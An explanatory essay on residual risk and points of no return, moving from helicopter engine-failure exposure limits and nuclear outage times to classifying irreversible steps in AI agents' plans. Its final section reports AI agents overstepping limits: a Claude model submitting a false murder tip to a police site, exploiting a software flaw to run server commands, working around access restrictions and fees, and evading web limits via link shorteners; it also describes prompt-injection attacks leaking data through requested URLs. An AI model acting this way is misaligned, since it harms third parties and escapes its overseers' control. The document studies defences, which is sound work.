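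According to Aviation Week's *Deciding Too Late To Go Around, Part 3*, the FAA did not require this but recommended in 2017 that operators choose their own points. It argued that operational factors were too varied for a single point and that operators knew their aircraft and flights best. The same article describes a later accident at the US airline Cape Air, in which the pilot also went around too late. The airline's policy is now that an aircraft is committed to stopping once it has landed.

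If the point of no return is tied to an event, such as touchdown or lift dump, the pilot doesn't have to estimate speed and remaining runway. But this also rules out some go-arounds that would have worked. In the example, a crew following Cape Air's rule would overrun at 17 m/s even if it noticed the poor braking after 5 seconds, when it could still have taken off with 792 m to spare. An operator that often lands on short or slippery runways might reasonably prefer a later point, provided the crew can recognise it without calculating anything during the landing roll.

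## Accepting the risk that remains

Some exposure can remain even with a lighter load, a shorter path and a well-placed decision point. Someone then has to accept the remaining risk or cancel the operation. Helicopter regulators start with a *target level of safety*, the probability of an unrecoverable failure per event that an authority has agreed to accept. From this they calculate how many seconds a crew may spend without a fallback. Nuclear regulators use a similar calculation to judge how many days a reactor may run with a safety system out of service.

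### The three performance classes

Under international standards, if a helicopter might be unable to fly on safely after an engine failure, the crew should choose routes, weather and light that allow a safe forced landing. According to CASA, the standards also let each country permit flights without this option, but the country should show how it will manage the risk.

Regulators divide flights into three performance classes according to what the crew can do after losing an engine:

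| Class | If one engine fails |
|---|---|
| 1 | The crew can land in the space available or fly on safely, at any stage. |
| 2 | The crew can fly on safely, except early in the takeoff or late in the landing, when it may have to make a forced landing. |
| 3 | The crew may have to make a forced landing at any stage. In a single-engine helicopter it always will. |

The class depends on the flight as well as the helicopter. The same twin-engine helicopter might leave an airport in class 1 and an oil platform in class 2, and CASA expects most operators to mix classes like this.

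A helicopter operating in performance class 2 or 3 must normally be able to make a safe forced landing. Under the CAA's *GM1 CAT.POL.H.400(c) General*, for example, a class 3 helicopter may fly to a clearing, but the operator needs a special approval if the clearing is in the middle of a forest.

A flight *with exposure* has a few seconds in which a safe forced landing is not assured. In its *GM1 CAT.POL.H.310 & CAT.POL.H.325 Take-off and landing*, the CAA regards an engine failure in those seconds as extremely remote, but accepts that the crew may be unable to land safely if it happens. CASA assumes that such a failure would kill or seriously injure someone, or destroy the helicopter. A very skilled or lucky crew might avoid this, but CASA does not let operators count on that.

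Exposure is therefore a concession, but in Australia some flights must meet at least the standard for class 2 with exposure. These are medical flights, flights in helicopters with 10 to 19 passenger seats, and passenger flights at night or on instruments. CASA normally restricts the class 2 with exposure standard to Category A helicopters.

### Where the nine seconds come from

CASA's target is a probability of 5 in 100 million, or 1 in 20 million, that an engine fails during the exposed part of one takeoff or landing. The basic limit of nine seconds follows in four steps:

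1. CASA assumes that a well-maintained turbine engine fails no more than once in 100,000 hours.
2. 100,000 hours is 360 million seconds, so the chance that one engine fails in any given second is 1 in 360 million.
3. In a twin, losing either engine is enough to cause an accident during the exposure. This doubles the chance to 1 in 180 million per second.
4. At that rate, the chance reaches 1 in 20 million after 180 ÷ 20 = 9 seconds.

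CASA's full formula is:

longest exposure in seconds = 360,000,000 × *k* × *R* ÷ (*n* × *P* × *F*)

Here *R* is the target, *n* is the number of engines, *P* is the number of failures per 100,000 hours, *k* is a confidence factor and *F* is a correction for high power. CASA sets *k* and *F* to 1, so for a twin the formula reduces to 9 ÷ *P*.

| Failures per 100,000 engine hours | Longest exposure that meets the target | Chance of a failure in nine seconds |
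|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 s | 1 in 6.7 million |
| 1 | 9 s | 1 in 20 million |
| 0.5 | 18 s | 1 in 40 million |
| 0.25 | 36 s | 1 in 80 million |

An operator that wants more than nine seconds has to obtain the actual failure rate for its type of helicopter and engine. If the manufacturer confirms only that the type meets the general standard, the limit stays at nine seconds. CASA does not accept a rate below 0.25, even if the actual record is better, so Australia's maximum is 36 seconds.

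A more reliable engine does not necessarily make these flights safer. An operator whose engines fail a quarter as often can keep its exposures to nine seconds and cut the risk by three-quarters, or use the full 36 seconds and leave the risk unchanged. Many operators will want to use the longer limit because it allows them to fly to sites with taller obstacles.

The top row of the table could apply in Britain. Under the CAA's *AMC1 CAT.POL.H.305(b) Helicopter operations without an assured safe forced landing capability*, sudden power losses should not exceed 1 per 100,000 engine hours over a moving five-year period, but the regulator may accept up to 3 if the trend is improving. At a rate of 3, the formula allows three seconds, but the helicopter in CASA's clearing example needs five just to accelerate. An operator that kept the nine-second limit would triple the risk. An improving trend is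 a reason to expect a lower risk later, but it doesn't protect the people who fly in the meantime. CASA may also accept a rate above 1, but only slightly.

#### The two factors set to 1

Setting *F* to 1 assumes that an engine is no more likely to fail at takeoff power than during the rest of the flight. The failure rate is an average over all flying hours, mostly in cruise, but the exposure occurs when the engines are running at high power. If takeoff power doubled the failure rate, the limit for an ordinary twin would fall to 4.5 seconds.

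Setting *k* to 1 treats the measured failure rate as the true rate. Suppose a fleet has flown 400,000 engine hours with one failure. Its measured rate is 0.25 per 100,000 hours, which would justify 36 seconds. But one failure is weak evidence, and the usual 95% upper bound on the true rate is about 1.2, which would justify only 7.6 seconds. The same measured rate from a larger fleet would be more reliable, but with *k* at 1 the formula treats the two fleets alike.

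### Why a single engine is not safer

The formula gives 18 seconds for a helicopter with one engine instead of two. The CAA's *Helicopter operations over a hostile environment located outside a congested area* includes this figure in its account of how the Joint Aviation Authorities, a former association of European regulators, introduced exposure. The arithmetic is right, because a single-engine helicopter has half as many engines that could fail during takeoff.

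The result is reversed for the rest of the flight, because a twin that loses an engine in the cruise can normally fly on, while a single-engine helicopter cannot. The CAA calls an environment hostile if it has nowhere safe to land, the occupants would have no protection from the elements, or rescuers could not reach them in time. The CAA estimates the risk of a catastrophic engine failure in such an environment at about 1 in 100,000 per flying hour.

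Suppose a single-engine and a twin-engine helicopter each fly for an hour over forest and use their full exposure limits during takeoff and landing. The twin loses all power in the cruise only if one engine fails and then the other does too. Suppose also that it needs 30 minutes to reach a landing site after the first failure, and that its engines fail independently.

| | Single-engine | Twin-engine |
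|---|---|---|
| Takeoff and landing | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10 million |
| One hour's cruise | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 billion |
| Whole flight | about 1 in 99,000 | about 1 in 10 million |

The single-engine flight is about a hundred times riskier, although its crew may spend twice as long exposed at each end. The real difference is smaller, because some causes, such as contaminated fuel, can stop both engines of a twin-engine plane.

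The CAA's guidance gives two grounds for approving single-engine helicopter flights over hostile terrain. The first is that the operator can show the flight carries less risk than other means of transport, which might be true where the alternative is a long journey by small boat. The second is that replacing the helicopter with a twin-engine one isn't economically justified, which may be a sensible reason to accept the risk but doesn't reduce it.

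### How small risks add up

A chance of 1 in 20 million sounds negligible, but the target applies to each takeoff or landing. Over 10,000 exposed events at the limit, the chance of at least one engine failure during exposure is:

10,000 × 5 ÷ 100,000,000 = 5 in 10,000, or 1 in 2,000

A crew exposed at both ends of every flight reaches this total after 5,000 flights. If an industry made a million exposed takeoffs and landings a year, all at the limit, it could expect one such failure about every 20 years. The true rate should be lower, since many exposures are shorter than the limit.

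The formula does not include the number of flights, so an operator can meet the target on every flight while its total risk grows in proportion to how many it flies. Anyone who sets a limit per action, for example for an AI agent, has to multiply that limit by the number of actions before deciding whether the total risk is acceptable.

### What else an operator has to do

The time limit protects people only if the engines stay as reliable as the calculation assumes. The CAA's *CAT.POL.H.305 Operations without an assured safe forced landing capability* therefore attaches conditions to each approval, and its *AMC2 CAT.POL.H.305(b) Helicopter operations without an assured safe forced landing capability* explains how to meet them. Australia sets similar conditions, and CASA also asks for an updated reliability figure every year.

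| Condition | What the operator does |
|---|---|
| Modifications | keeps the helicopter and engines at the standard the manufacturer has set for reliability in takeoff and landing |
| Maintenance | checks the oil for debris and tracks engine power, vibration and oil consumption |
| Usage monitoring | records flying hours and engine cycles, and how far and for how long an engine exceeds its temperature, torque or speed limits |
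| Failure reporting | tells the manufacturer about every engine failure, shutdown or loss of power control, whatever the cause |
| Procedures and training | writes down the takeoff and landing techniques and has crews practise them |
| Risk assessment | assesses the type of helicopter and operation and, in Australia, each site |
| Yearly review | obtains a new five-year average of the failure rate and responds to any lasting rise |

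Usage monitoring works partly by changing how people treat the engines. It helps crews avoid "hot starts", which overheat the turbine and can eventually make it burst. The CAA also reports that operators fly more carefully when they have such a system. British operators must keep the data available to the regulator for at least 24 months.

Failure reports from one operator help all the others, because the manufacturer combines them into the rate that everyone uses. Each report has to cover the symptoms, the phase of flight, the weather, the engine's age and the cause, if known. An operator that doesn't report an engine failure makes the published rate lower than the true rate.

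The site assessment covers who would get hurt, which the formula leaves out. CASA asks operators to consider people and important buildings near the site. In 2024 it added guidance on rotor downwash, which can harm people and objects on the ground even without an engine failure.

### Weak points in the calculation

The published failure rate depends on which failures the manufacturer counts. Both CASA and the CAA define a sudden power loss as the loss, in operation, of more than 30% of takeoff power without a clear warning early enough for the pilot to act. Leaving out failures that give good warning makes sense, since a crew that is warned can avoid taking off.

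The weighting of the remaining failures is harder to defend. Both regulators give the same example of an accepted counting method. Here it is applied to an invented fleet that has had 15 sudden power losses in 2 million engine hours:

| What investigators found | Weight | Events | Counted as |
|---|---|---|---|
| The engine, its installation or correctly performed maintenance caused the failure | 100% | 5 | 5 |
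| They examined the engine but could not identify a cause | 50% | 4 | 2 |
| Cause unknown, engine never examined, or unsuitable use or maintenance | 0% | 6 | 0 |

The method counts 7 of the 15 failures, which gives a rate of 0.35 and an exposure limit of nearly 26 seconds. Counting all 15 gives a rate of 0.75 and a limit of 12 seconds.

Leaving some of these out can be reasonable. If another operator abused its engines, its failures are weak evidence of a careful operator's risk, and an engine that nobody examined may have had nothing wrong with it. But the zero-weight group also includes accidents whose wreckage was never found or was totally destroyed. The method may therefore ignore some of the worst accidents, and a lack of evidence about an engine improves its record. A more cautious method would count unexplained failures in full until someone showed that they were irrelevant.

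Manufacturers can also give a past failure less weight if operators are required to make a modification that addresses its cause. This is reasonable if the modification works, but at first the reduction is based on an estimate of how well it will work.

CASA requires manufacturers to give CASA the detailed analysis but does not require them to show it to operators, for reasons of commercial confidentiality. An operator may therefore have to assess its own risk using a figure without being able to check how that figure was derived.

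The target covers only engine failure. CASA's warnings about rushed manoeuvres suggest that pilot error may well be the greater danger on a helideck. If pilots made a serious mistake on one takeoff in a million, that risk would be 20 times the target.

A helicopter that cannot meet a stricter class can also be allowed to fly in a less strict one, which may leave the people below with less protection. CASA notes that if an operator cannot meet the recommended weight limit for exposed flights over populated areas, some helicopters with no more than nine passenger seats may fly by day in class 3 instead. They must meet other conditions, and CASA strongly recommends identifying emergency landing areas.

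### Why regulators do not require full cover offshore

EASA's *Helicopter Height-Velocity (H-V) limitations* (2014) shows why regulators have been reluctant to eliminate exposure by requiring class 1 everywhere. Large Category A helicopters must normally stay out of the avoid region in their flight manuals, but offshore crews had been passing through it briefly for years under an exemption from the Joint Aviation Authorities. The European Union's new rules omitted the exemption, which was due to lapse on 28 October 2014, so EASA proposed changes to let the flights continue.

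EASA gave a practical reason and a safety reason for accepting the remaining risk. A helicopter has to carry less to stay out of the region, and EASA said the effect on flights to helidecks and other confined sites ranged from small to extremely limiting. It also reported that operators and authorities considered the existing method, a vertical climb followed by acceleration, the safest way to fly to such places, given the monitoring of engine reliability.

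A hypothetical case shows how both reasons could be right. Suppose class 1 would halve the number of workers a helicopter can carry, so the operator needs two flights instead of one. Exposure at both ends of a single flight adds a risk of 1 in 10 million. If all the other hazards of an offshore flight add up to 1 in a million, the extra flight adds ten times the risk that class 1 would remove. Each worker still makes only one flight, though, so the workers would be slightly safer in class 1. The additional risk comes from having a second crew and helicopter in the air.

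This argument depends on the size of the weight penalty, because where it is small, the operator can remove the exposure by leaving a few bags or one passenger behind. EASA reports that operators and authorities prefer the existing method, but that is their judgment rather than a comparison of accident rates, and operators have a commercial interest in carrying more.

### Running a reactor with a safety system out of service

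Nuclear plant operators accept a related kind of risk for days at a time. A reactor has safety systems, such as emergency pumps and diesel generators, that stand idle until something goes wrong. If one of them breaks down or needs maintenance while the reactor is running, the plant's licence sets a deadline for restoring it, called the *allowed outage time* or, in newer documents, the *completion time*. If the operators miss the deadline, they normally have to shut the reactor down.

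The plant usually still has a fallback during this period because its safety systems are duplicated. While one of two diesel generators is under repair, the other can still supply power if the plant loses its connection to the grid. The operators would be left without a fallback only after a second failure, whereas a single failure is enough to leave a helicopter crew in an avoid region without one.

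The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) explains how it judges requests for longer deadlines in Regulatory Guide 1.177. It issued the second revision as the NRC's *An Approach for Plant-Specific, Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (2021), still the latest version in the February 2026 list on the NRC's *Power Reactors (Division 1)* page. The first revision, the NRC's *An Approach for Plant-Specific, Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (2011), sets thresholds for the risk that one outage may add:

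| Kind of change | Added chance of core damage | Added chance of a large early release |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent | below 1 in a million | below 1 in 10 million |
| One-time only | below 1 in a million | below 1 in 10 million |
| One-time only, with effective measures to offset the risk | below 1 in 100,000 | below 1 in a million |

A large early release is an escape of radioactive material before people nearby have had time to protect themselves. Engineers calculate the added chance of core damage like this:

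added chance = (yearly rate with the system out − normal yearly rate) × length of the outage in years

Suppose a plant's normal rate of core damage is 2 in 100,000 per year, rising to 6 in 100,000 with one pump out of service. The outage adds 4 in 100,000 per year. A seven-day outage therefore adds:

4 ÷ 100,000 × 7 ÷ 365 = 0.77 in a million

This is below the core damage threshold, which the plant would reach after 9.1 days. But if a fifth of the additional core damage accidents led to a large early release, seven days would add a release probability of 1.5 in 10 million, which is above the release threshold for a permanent change. That threshold limits the outage to about 4.6 days. As with the helicopter, the time limit is the accepted risk divided by the risk added per unit of time.

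#### Controls beyond the thresholds

There is typically no limit on how often a plant can use a completion time. In the example, ten four-day outages in a year would each meet both thresholds but together add 4.4 in a million to the year's chance of core damage. The NRC therefore also judges permanent changes by their effect on the plant's total yearly risk, a check that the helicopter formula lacks.

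Plant staff must also avoid dangerous combinations of outages. They have to identify the equipment that must keep working while the system is out, and assess the whole plant's condition before planned maintenance starts. If something else breaks during the outage, they have to reassess the risk. A helicopter crew can't do this in nine seconds, so its operator has to do nearly all the checking beforehand.

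Measures to offset the risk can be as simple as testing a pump's duplicate before taking the pump out for maintenance. Like the Shuttle's engine check, this test finds a fault while the plant still has both systems. The NRC warns plants against relying too much on such measures, which depend on people carrying them out.

The NRC treats its thresholds as approximate and does not decide on the numbers alone. It argues that uncertainty matters less for completion times than for changes to a plant's design, because the same errors affect the estimates with and without the system. But the added risk is the difference between these two rates, so an error cancels only if it adds the same amount to both. If the model estimates both rates at half their true values, the added risk is also half its true value, and the true limit in the example would be about 2.3 days instead of 4.6.

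Shutting down carries risks too, and a plant's operator can argue that it is safer to keep running until the repair is made. The NRC accepts such comparisons but does not extend the deadline just because the alternative is dangerous. If every option carries too much risk, the operator should look for ways to reduce it. The same test would suit a helicopter operator who defends a long exposure by arguing that another route is worse.

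These rules may change, because Executive Order 14300, signed in May 2025, requires the NRC to revise its regulations and guidance wholesale.

### Who bears the risk and who agrees to it

Helicopter pilots know about the exposure and have trained for it, but their passengers may not know about it. An offshore worker who refuses to fly may lose the job, and a badly injured patient may be unconscious and unable to consent. The patient also stands to gain the most from the flight, so someone acting on the patient's behalf could reasonably accept a risk that would be hard to justify for a sightseeing trip.

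Regulators can limit how many people share the risk without asking each of them. The Joint Aviation Authorities limited some exempted flights to nine passenger seats in hostile areas away from towns, and to six at public interest sites, which are typically hospitals. The caps reduced the number of people on board who could die in one accident, though they did not make an engine failure less likely.

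People on the ground don't get the ride, and they usually have no choice about the risk. If a pad handles ten exposed takeoffs and landings a day, all at the limit, the chance that an engine fails during exposure there is about 1 in 5,500 per year. A neighbour is exposed to all 3,650 takeoffs and landings in that year, compared with four for a passenger who makes one return trip, although most engine failures would miss any particular house.

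CASA gives priority to the exposure of people on the ground when deciding whether to accept a higher engine failure rate. At night, it approves exposed passenger and cargo flights over populated areas only for operators with night-vision equipment, because pilots need to see people to steer away from them. But the operator, which earns money from the flight, still decides whether the neighbours of a particular pad should bear the risk.

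Neighbours of an American nuclear plant have a formal chance to object to changes in its licence. The NRC must by law publish notice of proposed changes to reactor licences, including changes to completion times. A notice published on 20 January (NRC, 2026) gave the public until 19 February to comment and until 23 March to request a hearing. The NRC can put a change into effect while a hearing request is pending if it finds that the change involves "no significant hazards consideration". Once the NRC approves a permanent change, the plant can use the new completion time in every later outage without consulting the neighbours again.

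## Finding the steps in an AI agent's plan that leave no fallback

An AI agent is a language model that acts through software tools. It reads files, queries databases, fills in web forms, sends email or pays bills by making *tool calls*, which are requests that name a tool and supply the details. A long job can take dozens of calls, so a person or program may approve the plan one segment at a time. Whoever approves a segment needs to know whether any step in it would make recovery impossible.

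Fallbacks in an agent's plan usually need to cover mistakes rather than tool breakdowns. A tool can work perfectly and still do the wrong thing because the agent misread the request, the user changed their mind, or an attacker planted instructions in a web page the agent read. The fallback is whatever can still undo the step or adequately make up for it.

### A false tip to the police

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carrying them out. One page belonged to PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect tips. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the model filled in the form to say it might have information about an unsolved murder and submitted it.

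Submitting the form was the point of no return, because it put the tip in the website's records, outside the agent's control. Before that, the agent could have cleared the fields or closed the page.

The tip ended up marked as spam, and the site never forwarded it to the police. The agent could not have counted on that.

Someone could still have limited the harm by telling the police that the tip was false. Anthropic did so on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026), 81 days after the model sent the tip. If a detective had received the tip in July, the correction would probably have come too late to save any work.

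Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists submitting a sensitive form as one of four kinds of unintended action. In the other three, Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, worked around a restriction to reach data behind a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on its web access. Anthropic judged that the known cases had minimal real-world impact. Fortune reports that in a separate incident a model submitted forms to a government website instead of stopping before submission, so correctly identifying a stopping point does not guarantee that an agent will stop there.

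### Why the tool's name does not settle the matter

In a browser, an agent may submit a form with the same "click" tool that it uses to open a menu. A database command that begins with SELECT normally only reads, but it can call a function that changes data.

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for restoring an earlier state exactly. A full record of that state must exist. The agent, or whoever it acts for, must be able to restore it without anyone else's help. And no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the change. A disclosure permanently fails the third condition, because deleting a message does not make its readers forget it.

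They tried out several undo procedures on invented data:

| Step | Way of undoing it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Edit a file | put back a saved copy | restores the file but erases anything a colleague has changed since |
| Commit work in Git, a version-control system | a "soft reset" | normally works, but loses the record of an unfinished merge |
| Create a database table | delete the table | normally works, but also deletes any row someone has added since |
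| Update a database row | roll back the transaction | fails, because the tool has already made the change permanent |
| Close a browser tab with unsaved text | reopen the tab | a plain text box came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and a rich-text editor came back empty in all three |

In the first and third cases, a check that compared the result with the original state would show a perfect recovery, even though the undo had destroyed a colleague's work. A planner therefore has to check that the undo both removes the mistake and keeps what other people have done since. Waghmare and Sufi managed both for a text file by merging the versions, as long as the two edits were in separate paragraphs. When both edits changed the same line, their procedure left the file unchanged for a person to resolve.

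A step that the agent can undo at first may also become permanent over time, even if the agent does nothing more. For example, a shop may accept cancellations only until it ships the order, and a company may keep its backups for only 30 days.

### Earlier work on learning agents

Researchers met this problem in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error. In *Leave no Trace* (2017), Eysenbach and colleagues trained two policies together. One attempted the task, while the other learned to return the simulated robot to its starting state and to estimate the chance that the return would succeed. When that estimate fell too low, the system abandoned the attempt and reset the robot while it still could. The estimate thus served as a learned warning of states from which the robot could not return, which are similar to inevitable collision states, where a vehicle can no longer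 avoid a crash.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues proposed a broader measure in 2018, called *relative reachability*. It penalises an agent for the states its action puts out of reach, compared with doing nothing:

penalty = average over all states *s* of max(0, *R*₀(*s*) − *R*₁(*s*))

*R*₀(*s*) is how easily the agent could reach state *s* if it had done nothing, and *R*₁(*s*) is how easily it can after acting. Suppose a room contains two vases, each either whole or broken, which gives four states. If the agent can break vases but not mend them, breaking one puts two of the four states out of reach, for a penalty of 0.5. Breaking both puts three out of reach, for a penalty of 0.75. A test that checks only whether the agent can return to the start gives the same result in both cases.

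Two papers from 2021 developed the learning approach. Grinsztajn and colleagues trained a network to predict which of two observations came first, reasoning that a change with an obvious order is probably hard to reverse. Thananjeyan and colleagues trained an agent to estimate risk and had it hand control to a separate recovery policy when the estimate was high.

These methods suit a simulated robot, which can fall over thousands of times while it learns, but an agent can't send thousands of real emails to learn which ones are mistakes. Nor can anyone list every state of a company's computers and the people who use them. Designers of tool-using agents have therefore relied more on what people already know about each tool. Some borrowed from databases, where a 1987 method called *sagas* pairs each step of a long transaction with a step that compensates for it. SagaLLM (2025) prepares these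 compensating steps for language-model agents and runs them in reverse order if the workflow fails.

### Four ways to find the steps

The most direct way is to write down a class for every tool in advance. Waghmare and Sufi use five:

| Class | What recovery would take | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | nothing to recover | act |
| R1, restorable | the agent can put back the recorded state, and no outsider has seen the change | act, then notify |
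| R2, compensable | a known further action at a limited, predictable cost | ask, or use a budget approved beforehand |
| R3, hard to recover | another person, an outside process or open-ended effort | ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | nothing can recall or make up for the effect | never act autonomously |

Their registry covers 536 tools on 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools. Each tool gets the class of its broadest effect, and rules lower the class for narrower uses, such as previewing a file edit without making it. A tool with no record counts as R4 unless trusted hints from its developer support a lower class. An organisation can lower a private file edit to R1 by saving the old version first. The edit keeps its original class if the save fails, and a backup can't lower the class of a disclosure.

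Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, sort actions into a similar set of four classes. Idempotent actions change nothing in the outside world, reversible ones have an exact inverse, compensable ones have an acceptable remedy, and irreversible ones have none. Their *reversibility ratio* then describes a whole task:

reversibility ratio = number of idempotent and reversible tools ÷ number of tools available for the task

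A travel task with eight tools for searching and drafting and two for making payments has a ratio of 0.8. The ratio is easy to calculate before the work starts, but it doesn't measure how much harm each tool could do or how often the agent will use it. Adding 12 more search tools would raise the ratio to 0.91 without making the payments any less risky. The ratio also gives a cancellable booking the same weight as the deletion of the only copy of a file.

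Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, search for a way back before each call that would change something. A person first records which tools can reverse or compensate for which others, and how much is lost in doing so. The software then looks at the current state of the database and tries to assemble a sequence of reversing actions. Each action scores between 0 and 1, and the sequence is only as good as its weakest action:

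score of sequence = lowest score of any action in it

The tested version refuses a call if it finds no complete sequence or if the best sequence scores below 0.80. Suppose undoing the call takes two actions, an exact reversal that scores 1 and a cancellation that scores 0.72 because of a large fee. The sequence scores 0.72, so the software refuses the call. If a smaller fee raised the cancellation's score to 0.81, the software would allow the call.

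The fourth way is to ask another language model whether the proposed action fits what the user wants. Kang and colleagues tested this with an adaptation of an earlier method, InferAct, in which a critic model makes this judgment after reading the conversation so far.

The three sets of written definitions mostly agree, as these examples show:

| Step | Waghmare and Sufi | Zhai and colleagues | Kang and colleagues |
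|---|---|---|---|
| Edit a private file after saving a copy | R1 | reversible | exact inverse, high score |
| Book a ticket that the agent can cancel for a fee | R2 | compensable | reduced score |
| Send an email to an outsider | R4 | compensable | external effect, score 0 |
| Delete the only copy of a file | R4 | irreversible | score 0 |

They classify messages differently. Zhai and colleagues call a sent email compensable because the agent can send a correction. The stricter class is the safer default, since the recipient may act before the correction arrives and, as in Philadelphia, the mistake may go unnoticed for months.

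### How reliable the labels are

None of these studies measures how often its method mislabels a step, because none has a trusted set of correct answers. Zhai and colleagues avoid the problem by using simulated tools that are already labelled by class. Kang and colleagues recorded 1,745 refusals but had no independent judgement of which refused calls would have done harm.

Waghmare and Sufi come closest. Their software gave the expected class in all 738 checks of its rules, but the expected answers came from the same rules, so this shows only that the program follows them. In a separate review, Sufi assessed 150 tools from the registry and rated 148:

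| | Tools |
|---|---|
| Same class as the registry | 75 |
| Higher (harder to undo) | 67 |
| Lower | 6 |

The sample included all 31 tools listed as restorable in the registry, but the review classified only two tools as restorable. Some of the disagreement came from different assumptions about whether outsiders would see a change and who could reverse it.

The review also provides some evidence about how well language models judge reversibility. An AI system proposed at least 139 of the 148 ratings, which Sufi approved in batches, and the registry was also drafted with AI assistance. Two AI-assisted assessments of the same tools therefore agreed only about half the time. The AI system was plainly wrong at least once, when it rated a browser search tool as having no effect because it had overlooked an option to write the results to a file.

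Developers' descriptions of their tools can also differ from the registry. The Model Context Protocol lets a developer mark a tool as read-only or destructive. Waghmare and Sufi converted these hints into classes for 481 tools, and 118 of the classes differed from the registry's. An agent relying on the hints could have used 20 of the tools without the approval that the registry requires. Ten of those 20 were irreversible according to the registry but marked as read-only in the hints. Another 41 tools required approval under the hints but not under the registry.

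### What each kind of error costs

Missing an irreversible step may allow permanent damage, while flagging a harmless step means that someone has to review it or the agent fails to do something useful. A designer can always reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other, to the extreme of preventing all harm by forbidding the agent to act.

Waghmare and Sufi estimated both costs by replaying 2,158 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, in simulated jobs such as customer service. In some runs, attackers had planted instructions in the data. The replay counted where three different rules would have paused the agent for approval:

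| Rule | Harmful steps caught in attacks | Pauses in 1,209 ordinary runs | Successful ordinary runs with no pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause at severe actions | 9 of 29 | 1,087 | 312 of 770 |
| Pause at anything that writes | 18 of 29 | 1,895 | 118 of 770 |
| Session guard | 29 of 29 | 1,904 | 119 of 770 |

The *session guard* records what the agent has done. Once the agent has read any data, the guard treats every call that could send data out as irreversible, unless the destination is on an approved list. All 11 additional catches depend on treating a visit to a web page as a possible leak, since an agent can disclose private data by putting it in the address it requests.

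The guard added only nine pauses to the rule for writes, but both rules would have interrupted about 85% of the ordinary runs that had succeeded. The perfect score is also weaker evidence than it looks, because it covers only the 29 of 47 successful attacks that Waghmare and Sufi could link to a particular step. Even if those 29 were a random sample, a rule that misses about one in ten attacks could still have caught them all.

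POLAR's false alarms block the agent's work outright, which can lower its task score. Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six models in simulated airline, retail and telecom customer service, with 150 attempted runs for each of the 18 combinations of model and industry. It improved the average task score in eight combinations. In the airline tests, it helped the four weaker models and hurt the two strongest. In retail, the score of gpt-oss-120B fell from 0.455 to 0.213. For that model, POLAR most often refused calls to return or exchange delivered goods, which customers are entitled to request.

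The search for a way back may not explain the gains. In a separate airline test with one of the weaker models, Kang and colleagues switched off most of the reversal rules, so that POLAR refused nearly every change. The score rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 under the full set of rules. A weak agent may do better just because something stops it from changing bookings.

The language-model critic improved nine of the 18 combinations, about as many as POLAR. It scored lower than POLAR for all six models in the airline tests but higher for five of the six in retail, perhaps because it considered what the customer wanted. The critic was GPT-4o-mini, a small and now outdated model, so a current model might judge much better. The critic's job was to judge the user's intentions, so the test didn't measure how well any model can tell whether an action is reversible.

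A rough calculation shows when a pause is worth its cost. If the reviewer catches every mistake, pausing pays when:

chance that the step is a mistake × harm if nobody can undo it > cost of the pause

If a check takes two minutes and one payment in 500 is wrong, checking every payment is worthwhile when a wrong one would do more harm than losing 1,000 minutes of work, or about 17 hours. Most wrong bank transfers would probably do that much harm, unlike most badly worded internal messages.

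Finding the right step to return to also saves work when plans change. In *Revisable by Design*, a simulated user changed the request just after the agent took a step that conflicted with the new request. One method went back only as far as the earliest conflicting step that the agent could not exactly undo. In 1,008 runs with DeepSeek-V3, split evenly among seven methods, it discarded 0.78 completed steps on average, compared with 11.41 for starting again, and the results were of about the same quality.

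The reversibility ratio was a worse guide to difficulty. Zhai and colleagues compared the same method with an agent that knew the final request from the start. The gap in quality, on a five-point scale, was 0.19 when every tool was reversible, then 0.77, 0.68 and 0.44 as the ratio fell to 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. (Their text gives the last gap as 0.87, which does not match the scores in their table.) The ratio separated fully reversible tasks from the rest but did not rank the rest by difficulty.

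### When an irreversible step leaves no fallback

All these methods look for steps that the agent cannot undo. Such a step leaves no fallback only if the agent may also be unable to continue safely, which depends on the rest of the plan.

Suppose an agent is arranging a trip to a conference, and the failure being considered is that no places are left. The agent has to buy a non-refundable flight and reserve a conference place, which it can cancel for free until 6 pm.

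| Order | If the conference turns out to be full |
|---|---|
| Flight first, then conference | the traveller has paid for a useless flight |
| Conference first, then flight | the agent stops before buying the flight |

A classifier flags the flight purchase in both orders, but the purchase puts the agent in an avoid region only in the first, and only until the conference confirms the place. In the second order, the agent already has what it needs to continue when it gives up the option of a free withdrawal. The second order can also leave the agent without a fallback if the named failure is that the flight has sold out and the agent discovers this after 6 pm. The segment's reviewer therefore needs to name the failures and follow each one through the steps in order, as well as look up each tool's class.

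### Whether the map can be complete

The case for a complete map is that an organisation gives its agents a limited set of tools, so engineers can test how to undo each one. They do not need to foresee everything if they treat unknown tools as irreversible. Mistakes in the map can also lead to better records. In the Git test, for example, a documented undo turned out to need an extra condition, which the registry can now include.

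A cautious default does not help when a known tool has the wrong label, as Git's commit tool did. POLAR is open to the same kind of mistake. If someone records that cancelling reverses a booking but forgets that booking also emails the traveller's employer, POLAR will find a way to undo the booking that leaves the email sent. Some tools run any command or program the agent writes, so their possible effects have no practical limit, and Waghmare and Sufi do not claim that their rules can classify arbitrary code reliably. They also assume that each tool does what the agent asked, and they did not test what happens when two people change the same data at once.

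Other people are harder to plan for, because their actions can make a step difficult to undo after the agent has taken it. A file edit is easy to undo until a colleague builds on it or an automated process sends the file to a customer. Like the planners for automated cars, an agent's planner can be cautious and assume that someone will see and act on anything it changes. Applied without exception, this assumption would stop the agent from working.

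A complete map is therefore realistic only inside a boundary where the organisation controls the data, the backups and everyone who can change them. Any call that crosses the boundary should count as irreversible unless someone has shown otherwise. This rule is demanding because much of what people want from agents happens outside the boundary, such as sending messages, buying things and publishing. Of the 203 tools in the registry that have any effect, 115 are already in class R4.

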